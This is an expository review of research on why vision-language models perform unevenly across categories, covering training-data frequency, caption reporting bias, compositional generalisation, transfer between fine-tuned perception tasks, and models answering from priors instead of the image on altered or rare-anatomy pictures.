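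Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, estimated pretraining frequency less directly, from how often each emotion's name appears in Google Books, a collection of digitised printed books. They asked VLMs to identify 11 emotions in short videos, using 45 test videos per emotion. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most examples of an emotion and is usually right when it names that emotion.

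Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.60 for happiness and 0.09 for helplessness, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.54 and zero. The correlation between an emotion word's frequency in English books and its F1 score was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen. With only 11 emotions, the 95 percent confidence interval for Gemini's correlation is wide, from roughly 0.37 to 0.94.

Word frequency in books may not match word frequency in image captions, and "neutral" has many uses unrelated to faces. Agarwal and colleagues call the measure a "correlative, non-causal" proxy. Emotions with common names may also be easier to recognise. A smile, for example, is easier to see than helplessness. The two models' scores across emotions correlated with each other about as strongly as they did with word frequency.

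Agarwal and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that the errors run mostly in one direction. If two emotions merely looked alike, a model should confuse them about equally often in both directions. Qwen2.5-VL labelled 12 of the 45 disappointment videos as sadness but only two of the 45 sadness videos as disappointment. It also labelled 26 disappointment videos as neutral but only one neutral video as disappointment.

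Qwen2.5-VL seems to answer "neutral" whenever an expression is faint or brief, whether the emotion is rare or not, so its errors involving "neutral" are weaker evidence for the frequency explanation than they seem. Happiness is common in this dataset, yet the model labelled 18 of the 45 happiness videos as neutral and only one neutral video as happiness, an imbalance as large as the one between anxiety and neutral. The confusion of disappointment with sadness fits the frequency explanation better.

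Agarwal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 videos, with equal numbers for each emotion. Its average F1 score rose from 0.245 to 0.315, and its score for helplessness from zero to 0.28, so the model could evidently learn to recognise some emotions it had been missing. But it now answered "helplessness" too often, and only about a fifth of those answers were right. Its score for disappointment also fell. The comparison was with the model before any fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from training on this kind of video rather than from balancing the emotions.

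Rare physical objects cause similar errors. In an example from *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B mistakes a clearly visible bollard (a short post that keeps cars off a pavement) for a traffic light. Hu, Ni and colleagues improved performance on rare objects without retraining the VLM. They learned a vector for each rare class from example images and descriptions, used these vectors to adjust the image information entering the language model, and added the names of likely objects to the question.

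The improvement shows that the language model can often use the right name once it has help. It is weaker evidence about why the VLM failed alone, because a separate detector does part of the recognition and supplies candidate answers. Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to scarce training examples, but they start from this assumption and do not count the examples.

### Is rarity the cause?

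Rare categories may be harder to tell apart, have worse labels or go by unfamiliar names. Any of these could produce a correlation between frequency and accuracy even if the number of examples had no effect. Experiments that change the training data, or change only the category's name, can separate these explanations.

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) removed a few concepts, including pizza, umbrella and toothbrush, from the image-text pairs used to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. They chose concepts that the vision encoder had already learned to classify from images alone and that the language model knew as words. They then showed the trained VLM about 100 images of each concept and checked whether its answer contained the concept's name.

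A model trained without certain concepts, such as pizzas and umbrellas, named them correctly in 21.5 percent of cases, compared with 87.3 percent for the same model trained on the full data. The confidence intervals (11.9 to 32.8 percent and 80.0 to 94.1 percent) do not overlap. Two much smaller models trained without the concepts named them correctly in less than 4 percent of cases. Missing examples can therefore cause a failure by themselves, because difficulty and bad labels cannot explain the drop for concepts that are easy to recognise and have clear names.

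The experiment compared training on zero examples of a concept with training on the usual number, so it doesn't show how performance changes between 100 and 1,000 examples. It also used a vision encoder trained without text. CLIP's encoder was trained with text, so a VLM that uses it might do better on a concept that is missing only from the later training.

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a less extreme experiment, which used a method called DynamiCS to show a CLIP model rare concepts more often during training. On ImageNet's rare concepts, the resulting model did better than a standard one that had seen twice as many examples in total, and it lost very little on common concepts. This is good evidence that raising the frequency of rare concepts helps.

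DynamiCS also beat a random selection of the same size at every frequency level, including the most common concepts, so some of its advantage seems to come from choosing better examples in general. Some common classes still had low accuracy, which more examples alone are unlikely to fix.

Parashar and colleagues kept the CLIP model and the test images fixed, and replaced each concept's official name with its most frequent synonym in the training captions. Average accuracy rose from 52.5 to 56.9 percent on the rarest fifth of concepts, and from 65.7 to 67.8 percent on the others. Some of the errors on rare concepts therefore came from the use of a rare name rather than from an inability to recognize the thing itself. The common name may also be clearer. "Thorn apple" suggests a fruit with thorns, and the image generators DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL drew the plant incorrectly until Parashar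 and colleagues used its other name, "datura".

Their other remedy was to retrieve up to 500 training images for each concept and train a simple classifier on this more balanced set. If imbalance were the main problem, the rare concepts should have gained the most. On ImageNet they did, but only slightly, with 3.7 points against 3.0 for the common concepts. Across all nine test sets, however, the common concepts gained 6.8 points and the rare ones 3.5. The comparison is imperfect because some rare concepts had almost no images to retrieve. For certain types of satellite picture, for example, LAION contained at most one usable image. But the large gains on common concepts show that they too had room to improve.

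### Why CLIP copes better than its data suggests

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that a class's frequency in the training data predicted its accuracy less strongly for CLIP than for an ordinary image classifier. The relation also weakened as the training data grew, which agrees with the flatter line for LAION-400M. Frequency was even more weakly related to how often CLIP gave a class as its answer, so the model was not simply guessing common classes.

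CLIP's training method is one reason it learns less of a preference for common classes than an ordinary ImageNet classifier does. The classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step, so a rare class always competes with every common one. CLIP compares each image only with the texts in the current batch. In Wen and colleagues' data, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained about 600 different classes. Many common classes are missing from any one step, so the model has fewer chances to learn to prefer them over a rare one.

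Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with a random subset of the classes at each step. The smaller the subset, the less the classifier favoured common classes. It became about as robust as a CLIP model trained on simple captions ("a photo of a" followed by the class name). Subsets of around 100 classes worked best on their data, because very small ones improved accuracy less.

Wen and colleagues trained CLIP on the same images with different amounts of text, from class names alone to a full title, description and tags. More descriptive text raised overall accuracy and weakened the link between how often a class appeared in the training data and how accurately the model recognized it. The link also weakened when the images within each class were more varied, and when the training data included concepts outside the test, which may share useful features with the tested ones. An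 ordinary classifier can use those extra concepts only if someone labels them.

This robustness has limits. When Wen and colleagues left some classes with one training image or none, a CLIP model trained from scratch on fewer than half a million image-text pairs failed on those classes too. It did much better with a text encoder pretrained on a large dataset, which had learned how the missing classes relate to others. The image encoder could use those relationships.

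Frequency may explain less of CLIP's unevenness than expected, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the test classes themselves explain the rest. CLIP models trained on at least 400 million pairs confused their worst classes with only a few similar ones and could mostly tell them apart from the great majority of others. Some of these distinctions are hard, and some barely exist. ImageNet, for example, has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses", and a model could not learn which of the two a picture belongs to from any amount of training data.

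These results may not carry over to VLMs. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the performance of text-generating models closely followed how often the relevant knowledge appeared in their training data, and suggest that such models may depend more on frequency than CLIP does. One possible reason is that a VLM's language model chooses each token from its entire vocabulary, so "traffic light" can always compete with "bollard".

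## Why learning one category may not teach the next

A model would need fewer examples of each category if it could recognise rare cases as combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has seen black shoes and brown horses can recognise a black horse at first sight. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation.

Black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so every black object in the training data helps a model recognise the next one. But pictures taken before an event share no visible feature that a model could learn as "before". One taken before a football match might show an empty pitch, and one taken before an exam might show a student with a pile of notes. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* uses this contrast to explain why a model learns little from the few captions that do mention relations like "before".

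### What captions leave out

People who write captions tend to leave out what seems obvious or unimportant, which is called reporting bias. Someone posting a photograph from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". Training on the first caption gives a model no practice with numbers or with the word "behind", although the photograph shows how many people there are and where they are standing.

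The paper explains the omissions with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Counting six cats takes effort, and "a group of cats" is usually informative enough. "A cat left of a dog" is ambiguous, because it could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. People don't mention that something is absent, as in "there are no parrots," unless someone expected it to be there.

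To measure the bias, the researchers searched training captions for keywords linked to four skills. They then checked 100 matches per skill in each dataset by hand and removed captions such as "jeans under $25". The table gives the estimated percentage of texts that really use each kind of language.

| Training data | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
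| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The spatial keyword list had only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", and the negation list had only "not" and "n't". The researchers sampled captions to look for missing words, but the counts still leave out "above", "behind" and "without", so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

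Captions written by a language model have the same gaps. GPT-4 wrote much of the LLaVA-1.5 data, and about half of the apparent counting examples in it failed the manual check. Many of the false matches had wrong counts or described something as "left of" an object when it was on the right.

Rarity alone cannot explain why models have trouble with spatial language. LAION-2B has about two billion captions, so a spatial term that appears in only 0.1 percent of them would still have about two million examples, while CLIP recognises many objects that have only a few thousand matching pairs. For the argument to work, a model must also learn less from each example of a relation than from each example of an object.

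One reason is that relations vary in appearance. Another is that during training, CLIP only has to tell an image's own caption from the others in the batch. If the other captions describe cars and cakes, the words "cat" and "table" are enough to match an image to "a cat under a table", so the model can ignore "under".

### More data, larger models and more languages

The researchers tested each skill with questions about pictures. For spatial language, a model had to choose among four captions that placed one household object on, under, to the left of or to the right of another. In the other tests, it had to count two to ten objects, find the one true caption of the form "a photo of a [thing] that is not [attribute]", and decide whether a scene came before or after an event. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. People scored 100% on every test.

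| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| The same design, with translated captions added | 27.4 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 51.5 |
| CLIP, large (ViT-H/14) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
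| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

CLIP did worse than chance on negation because it ignored the word "not". Each question had four captions, and the three wrong ones negated an attribute that the object did have, so a model that ignores "not" prefers one of those three.

The researchers compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion image-text pairs. Larger models and more data sharply reduced errors on ImageNet but not on spatial or temporal questions. Errors on negation fell only slightly and stayed near 87 percent. Counting improved, but according to the fitted trend, reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Counting is also the skill that LAION captions mention most. However, the counting pictures came from LAION, so the models may have seen some in training.

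Adding captions translated into English from other languages lowered three of the four scores. The researchers conclude that speakers of every language leave out the same things. That is plausible, but they measured the model's accuracy and did not count the words in the translated captions, so the scores could have fallen for another reason.

The paper's title overstates its results for VLMs. With the same training data, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 24 points higher than LLaVA-1.5-7B on spatial questions, but gained little or did worse on the other three skills. Scale did not produce spatial skill in CLIP, but in LLaVA the larger language model evidently learned more from the available examples.

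### Asking annotators for what they omit

If people leave out counts and negations because nobody needs them, asking for them should make captions include them more often. The researchers had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them adapted from existing datasets. PixMo is the set of captions collected for Molmo. The table shows how many of the 100 captions used each kind of language.

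| Kind of language | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions asking for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions ask for object counts and positions, and annotators supplied more of both, but they added almost no temporal language until they were asked to. Adding a 50-word minimum to the COCO instructions roughly doubled the share of captions with spatial or counting language, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or temporal language.

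It is less certain whether such captions would make a better model, because the researchers could not afford to collect a full training set. Instead, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, the same share as in their captions. This model scored 54.4 percent on the counting test. A copy fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary examples scored 50.7 percent, and the original model scored 49.8 percent. The two fine-tuned models differ by about 19 questions out of 507, which could be sampling noise. The counting examples also came from an existing question set rather than the new captions.

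### Familiar objects in new combinations

Object names are common in captions, so compositional generalisation has a better chance of working with objects. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP models could handle objects they had seen separately but never together. From two standard sets of captioned photographs, they kept the examples whose objects all appeared somewhere in a model's training data, but never all in the same image-text pair. The model then had to rank the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, in its top ten.

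The models found the right photograph about as often for new combinations as for known ones. Finding the right caption was slightly harder with new combinations. In both directions, success rose steadily with the average pretraining frequency of the separate objects, which Wiedemer and colleagues calculated as a geometric mean:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

where f₁ to fₙ are the numbers of training pairs containing each of the n objects. Suppose cats appear in a million pairs and accordions in 100. The geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. Multiplying either count by ten raises it equally, but that takes nine million more pairs with cats and only 900 more with accordions. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore advise developers to balance how often objects appear. The same log-linear pattern that holds for single objects seems to extend to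 combinations, with the rarest object holding back the rest.

Their definition of a new combination is broad, though. A photograph of a cat, a chair, a lamp and a book counts as new if the four never appeared together, even if every pair of them did. This may be why 89 to 98 percent of the examples in the caption-finding test counted as new, compared with 17 to 44 percent in the photograph-finding test. An object also counted as present only if the caption named it, so reporting bias makes some familiar combinations look new when the photograph showed both objects but the caption named only one.

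Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the company an object keeps does matter. They measured how often two words share a caption, relative to chance, with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log( p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word)) )

If two words each appear in 1 percent of captions, they would appear together in 0.01 percent by chance. PMI is positive if they appear together more often than that and negative if less often. Dividing by the words' separate frequencies removes the effect of one word being rare.

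Qu and Xie had an image generator draw 200,000 scenes, each pairing an ImageNet object with something else, and asked CLIP to name the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5 percent of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5 percent with the lowest. The generator might have drawn strange pairs badly, so they also pasted small pictures of other things onto real photographs, and the gap was still 10 points. Larger CLIP models narrowed the gap on the generated scenes only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

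Training CLIP on photographs with pasted objects shrank the gap on new photographs of that kind to 1 point, but hardly changed the link between PMI and accuracy on the generated scenes. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on drawn clocks brought similarly narrow improvements.

In Wiedemer and colleagues' test, the caption names all the objects, so each one helps to identify the photograph, whereas in Qu and Xie's test, CLIP has to name one object while the other acts as a distraction. CLIP can evidently recognise familiar objects in new combinations, but less reliably when the combination is unusual.

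VLMs built on CLIP show a similar pattern. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA-1.5-7B was about 15 points more accurate when the words in a question and its correct answer often appear together in LAION captions, as measured by PMI, than when they seldom do. This result is harder to interpret because the language model may guess an answer that usually goes with the question's words without relying much on the image.

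### Variety matters more than quantity

Neither study changed which combinations a model saw in its original training. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied them by training small image models from scratch on simple pictures, such as coloured digits. When two properties had three values each, the models saw six of the nine combinations in training. They were almost perfect on those six, but much worse on the other three.

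Accuracy on digits fell by about 78 percent, while in every dataset accuracy on at least one property, such as an object's colour, fell by no more than 17 percent. The two properties had the same number of training examples, so an uneven profile can arise without any difference in frequency. The models probably relied on whichever property was easier to see.

Even after the models saw four times as many pictures of the same combinations, their accuracy was still 60 to 80 percent lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones. That test used only three combinations, and each colour appeared with only one shape, so no number of pictures could have shown a model which label meant the colour and which the shape. Adding combinations helped steadily. Once models had seen more than three-quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest passed 90 percent in most datasets. *Do Diffusion Models Learn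 to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that image generators also benefited from more variety when the total number of training images was held fixed.

Uselis and colleagues also looked at the vectors inside the models. In those that generalised well, the vectors for separate properties roughly added up:

vector(black horse) ≈ vector(black) + vector(horse)

If a model represented each combination exactly as the sum of its property vectors, and those vectors were sufficiently independent, seeing each value in two combinations would be enough to learn all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 combinations would be enough to handle the other 80. A later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), argues that under standard training a model needs this additive structure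 to handle every combination. CLIP partly has this structure, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

Adding vectors works for colours but not for relations, because the vectors for "cat", "on" and "person" have the same total whether the cat is on the person or the person is on the cat. A model needs some further way to record which one is on the other.

Recent VLMs handle short descriptions of this kind fairly well. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models check a detail alone and within a longer caption. A model might decide whether a picture shows a sofa or a chair, then choose between two full captions that differ only in that word. A small CLIP model scored 69.5 percent on single details and lost about 2 percent of that accuracy with full captions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.8 percent on single details and lost almost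 nothing with full captions. People scored about 94 percent on both.

Most of the remaining errors therefore concern the details themselves. Some of those details are relations, such as "The sofa is in the living room", which already require a model to combine two objects. Gandhi and colleagues also found that adding attributes to a caption made each attribute harder to check, even for the recent VLMs, while adding objects or relations made little difference.

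### Training on one perception task and testing the others

Categories can be skills, such as counting and judging depth, as well as subjects, such as clocks, colours and cats. Skills might also support one another, and fine-tuning can test whether they do. In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL on one of 13 perception tasks at a time and tested them on all 13. They repeated every run with four random seeds. The tasks came from BLINK, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that people find easy.

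A gain of five points means more at 90 percent accuracy than at 40. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore divided each change by the room left for improvement:

transfer = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100 − accuracy before)

The perfection gap factor divides the change in a model's score by the gap between its starting score and 100 percent. A rise from 40 to 50 percent gives 10/60, or about 0.17, and a rise from 90 to 95 percent gives 0.5. The factor cannot exceed 1, but it has no similar limit for losses. A fall from 98 to 90 percent gives −4, so a loss on a task the model had almost mastered can dominate an average.

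Training on semantic correspondence helped other tasks more than average at every model size. In this task, a model matches a point in one picture, such as a cat's ear, with the equivalent point in another. Training on functional correspondence, which matches points by how people use them, harmed other tasks more than average, though the effect was statistically significant only in the two smaller models. Relative depth (which of two points is closer) and visual similarity (which of two pictures looks more like a third) gained the most from training on other tasks. Training on other tasks most consistently harmed forensic detection, which means spotting computer-generated pictures.

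Some groups of tasks all helped one another, and others all harmed one another. The table gives the largest group of each kind, or one of them if several tie.

| Model | Tasks that helped one another | Tasks that harmed one another |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | Relative depth, reflectance, visual correspondence | Art style, counting, object localisation, spatial relations |
| 7B | Relative depth, reflectance, visual similarity, multi-view reasoning | Counting, functional correspondence, jigsaw |
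| 32B | Art style, counting, functional correspondence, jigsaw, relative depth, reflectance, spatial relations, visual correspondence, visual similarity | Forensic detection, multi-view reasoning, object localisation, semantic correspondence |

The groups of three are weak evidence of a shared skill. There are 286 ways to choose three tasks from 13, and if each task helped or harmed another at random, four or five of those groups would consist entirely of tasks that help one another. The group of nine in the 32B model is far too large to be explained by chance.

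Counting, art style and spatial relations harmed one another in the 3B model but helped one another in the 32B model. Whether two tasks help each other therefore depends on the model as well as the tasks. A larger model may have enough capacity to learn one task without disrupting another, or it may represent what the tasks share more clearly.

The amount of training also varied widely between tasks. Sachdeva and colleagues trained for 100 steps on forensic detection and 2,000 on functional correspondence, but trained on counting for one pass through 250,000 examples. In the 3B model, longer training produced stronger transfer, so part of the ranking may reflect training time. But the broad pattern of help and harm stayed similar as training continued.

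Shared question formats may partly explain why training on one task helps with another. Fine-tuning changed the models' weights most similarly for the visual similarity, jigsaw and art style tasks, which all require comparing several pictures. These three tasks also helped one another in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a different model. They may share a visual skill, or training on one may only teach a model to keep track of which picture is which.

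Transfer to video was selective too. Training the 3B model to count objects in still pictures closed 14 percent of its remaining gap on counting objects in videos, but made it worse at recalling the order in which objects appeared. The 7B model changed in the same directions, but by less.

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem. *Vero* (2026) trained each model on a single category of visual task and found that the models learned different reasoning habits, which they showed even on the same test questions. It concludes that transfer between domains "is not guaranteed" and recommends training on a broad mixture.

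### Do models lack a general skill?

An uneven profile can come from a mixture of general and missing skills. In these results, CLIP's recognition of objects carries over to most new combinations, so that skill is fairly general, but CLIP has almost no grasp of "not". A failure in one category is therefore poor evidence about the rest. For example, a model that can count apples but not chairs may still have some general ability to count.

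Fine-tuning alone cannot show whether two categories depend on the same skill. If training on counting doesn't improve spatial reasoning, the two may be separate skills, or the model may already have learned the part they share. If spatial reasoning gets worse, the training may have overwritten something useful. A better test would train a model on varied cases of one skill, then test it on held-out cases that need the same procedure. Uselis and colleagues did this for simple shapes and colours, but none of these studies did it for a full-sized VLM.

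Even the missing-caption explanation is hard to test when a model's training data is undisclosed. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.3 percent on the spatial questions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, far above the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B. That score could be the result of deliberately collected spatial descriptions, computer-generated ones, or a better training method. Qu and Xie's LAION counts predicted LLaVA's accuracy about equally well when its vision encoder was OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private, but such counts don't measure the examples that a developer pays annotators to write.

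## When the model answers from expectation instead of the image

A VLM can sometimes answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture, because the answer is nearly always the same. Most dogs have four legs, so a model that answers "four" to "How many legs does this dog have?" will usually be right even if it ignores the photograph. A model's prior is what it expects before using the image. The tendency of models to read clocks as 10:10 may be one example of a prior at work. A strong prior produces an uneven capability profile, with high accuracy on typical cases and low accuracy on unusual ones that people find just as easy.

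### What a prior does to a score

Suppose a test consists of counting the visible legs in 100 ordinary photographs of dogs, and one leg is hidden in two of them. A model that always answers "four" scores 98 percent. If someone edits the photographs so that every dog has three or five visible legs, the same model scores 0 percent with the same answers. On a test with 95 ordinary photographs for every five altered ones, it would score about 93 percent (0.95 × 98), and nobody could tell from that score that it cannot count legs.

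Real models do use the picture to some extent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with evidence, gives

odds of five legs after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the picture would be if the dog had five legs rather than four. If the prior is 98 percent for four legs and 2 percent for five, the prior odds of five are 1 to 49, so the evidence must be stronger than 49 to 1 before "five" becomes the better answer. The evidence from a blurred photograph might be only 20 to 1, in which case "four" would still be the better answer. Relying on a prior is therefore reasonable when the picture is unclear, but it is a fault when the model gives the usual answer even though the picture clearly shows something else.

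### Altered pictures of familiar things

Researchers test for this fault with counterfactual images, which contradict something that is usually true. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,392 images covering seven subjects, with each picture included at three sizes. They first tested five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on 66 unaltered pictures of the familiar subjects, and all five answered every question correctly. The table gives their average accuracy on the main test, and that of the later GPT-5.

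| Images | Average of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Car and shoe logos with altered parts | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Flags with one star or stripe too many or too few | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess and xiangqi boards with a missing or replaced piece | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Game boards with an extra or missing row or column | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% | 48.5% |
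| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| **Average** | **17.1%** | **30.7%** |

The five models gave the usual answer, such as four legs for a dog, 75.7 percent of the time. When Vo and colleagues ran two of the models five times on each question, average accuracy was 17.9 percent, and pass@5, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in five attempts, was 26.6 percent. Chance variation between attempts therefore explains few of the failures.

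The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models knew the subjects, but not that they could count the parts. A low score on altered pictures could come from a strong prior or from poor counting. The evidence for a prior is strong for animals, because about 94 percent of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs, and people could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. The evidence is weaker for game boards, because counting the lines on a Go board is laborious, and a model that cannot do it would fail on an altered board even without a prior.

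The illusion questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models averaged 50.9 percent, but they scored 78.0 percent on the original illusions and 23.7 percent on versions with the opposite answer. The grids show that an expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented the grid patterns, so the models could not have memorised them, yet 56 percent of the wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

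Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.1 to 38.1 percent and cut the share of usual answers from 75.7 to 35.1 percent. Accuracy rose by only 21 percentage points while usual answers fell by about 41, because other wrong answers rose by about 20. Weakening the prior therefore did not always lead the models to count correctly.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes better because it mostly uses small counts. It contains 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Across 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, average accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on the ordinary images to 49.5 percent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 percent on the ordinary images and 97.5 percent on the altered ones.

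A simple calculation shows how often the models may have relied on a prior. Let w be the share of questions a model answers from its prior, and v its accuracy on the rest. If the prior is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on altered ones, then

accuracy on ordinary images = w + (1 − w)v

accuracy on altered images = (1 − w)v

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves w, which is 42.1 percent. This is close to the 39.1 percent of altered images for which the models gave the usual number. Solving the same equations for v gives about 85 percent. These are rough estimates because a real model may combine its prior with the image rather than choose one or the other.

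On altered images, accuracy fell from 69 percent when there were two parts to 20 percent when there were seven or more. On ordinary images, accuracy did not decline as the number of parts grew. Counting gets harder with more parts, but recalling that a spider has eight legs is no harder than recalling that a bird has two, so this difference also suggests that answers about ordinary images come from recall.

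The prior also affected answers about some altered images much more than others. Models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of images with a missing part, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with extra parts. Their accuracy was 82 percent on altered images of housing and 20 percent on altered images of bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, at 96.9 percent, but scored 47.5 percent on altered ones, compared with 64.6 percent for Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model.

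### Rare anatomy

Image generators made many of these pictures, and counting the legs of a five-legged puma has little practical use. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tests the same problem on real medical images. Some people are born with six fingers on a hand, with their organs in mirror image, or with a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys have grown together (about one person in 500).

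The researchers collected 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. They used public sources, including the radiology site Radiopaedia, the chest X-ray collection CheXpert and collections of bone and dental X-rays. Two doctors also gave permission to use their images of horseshoe kidneys. The set includes X-rays, ultrasound, photographs and four other types of image. Each of the 34 questions asks for a simple observation, such as the number of kidneys or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on, and has both typical and rare examples.

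The ten models in the main comparison averaged 73 percent on typical anatomy and 34 percent on rare anatomy. Across all 25 models, the averages were 71 and 28 percent. Mayer and colleagues also measured the bias rate, the share of images of rare anatomy for which a model gave the answer that would be right for typical anatomy. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions.

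| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 42.9% | 11.1% | 36.0% |

The students' scores also dropped on rare anatomy, by 8 points, so some of the rare images may be harder to read. But GPT-5's score dropped by 36 points. For patients with a single fused kidney, the models answered 96 percent of the time that there were two separate kidneys.

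The bias rate can overstate bias because some questions have only two plausible answers. If the tip of the heart is on the right, a model that guesses "left" at random counts as biased. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model reads images well. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate of the models in the table because many of its wrong answers matched neither typical anatomy nor the image.

Medical training did not solve the problem. MedGemma 4B scored 26 points higher than Gemma 3 4B, a general model with the same architecture, on typical anatomy but 4 points lower on rare anatomy, as one would expect if training had taught it what bodies usually look like without making it better at noticing exceptions. The other medical models also did poorly on rare anatomy, with 11 to 26 percent correct.

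Warning the models that an image might show rare anatomy raised accuracy on the rare images by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 points for the other. A much stronger prompt told three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy and named a specific unusual answer. GPT-5's accuracy on rare images rose from 44 to 95 percent because the prompt had supplied the correct answer. Its accuracy on typical images, where the suggested answer was wrong, fell from 80 to 42 percent because the model followed the prompt over the image on many questions it had been able to answer correctly.

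### Expectations about lions and about questions

*VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025) distinguishes two priors that a model brings to a question. The semantic prior is the expectation that a general statement such as "lions have manes" holds for each lion. The pragmatic prior is the expectation that the image and the text belong together and that both matter to the answer. The pragmatic prior probably comes from instruction tuning, in which the question is nearly always about the image.

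To separate the two, they collected 1,601 photographs of exceptions, such as lionesses and three-legged cats, and the same number of photographs of typical examples. They then asked 11 open VLMs both general questions and questions about the animal or object shown. The table gives the correct answers for one example.

| Question | Photograph of a male lion | Photograph of a lioness |
|---|---|---|
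| Do lions have manes? | Yes | Yes |
| Does this lion have a mane? | Yes | No |

A model that relies too heavily on its semantic prior will say that a lioness in a photograph has a mane. Most of the models were less accurate when asked about such exceptions, but four were more accurate. A model that relies too heavily on the pragmatic prior will answer "no" when it is shown a lioness and asked whether lions have manes. This second effect was stronger. With photographs of exceptions, most models did worse on the general question than on the question about the animal shown.

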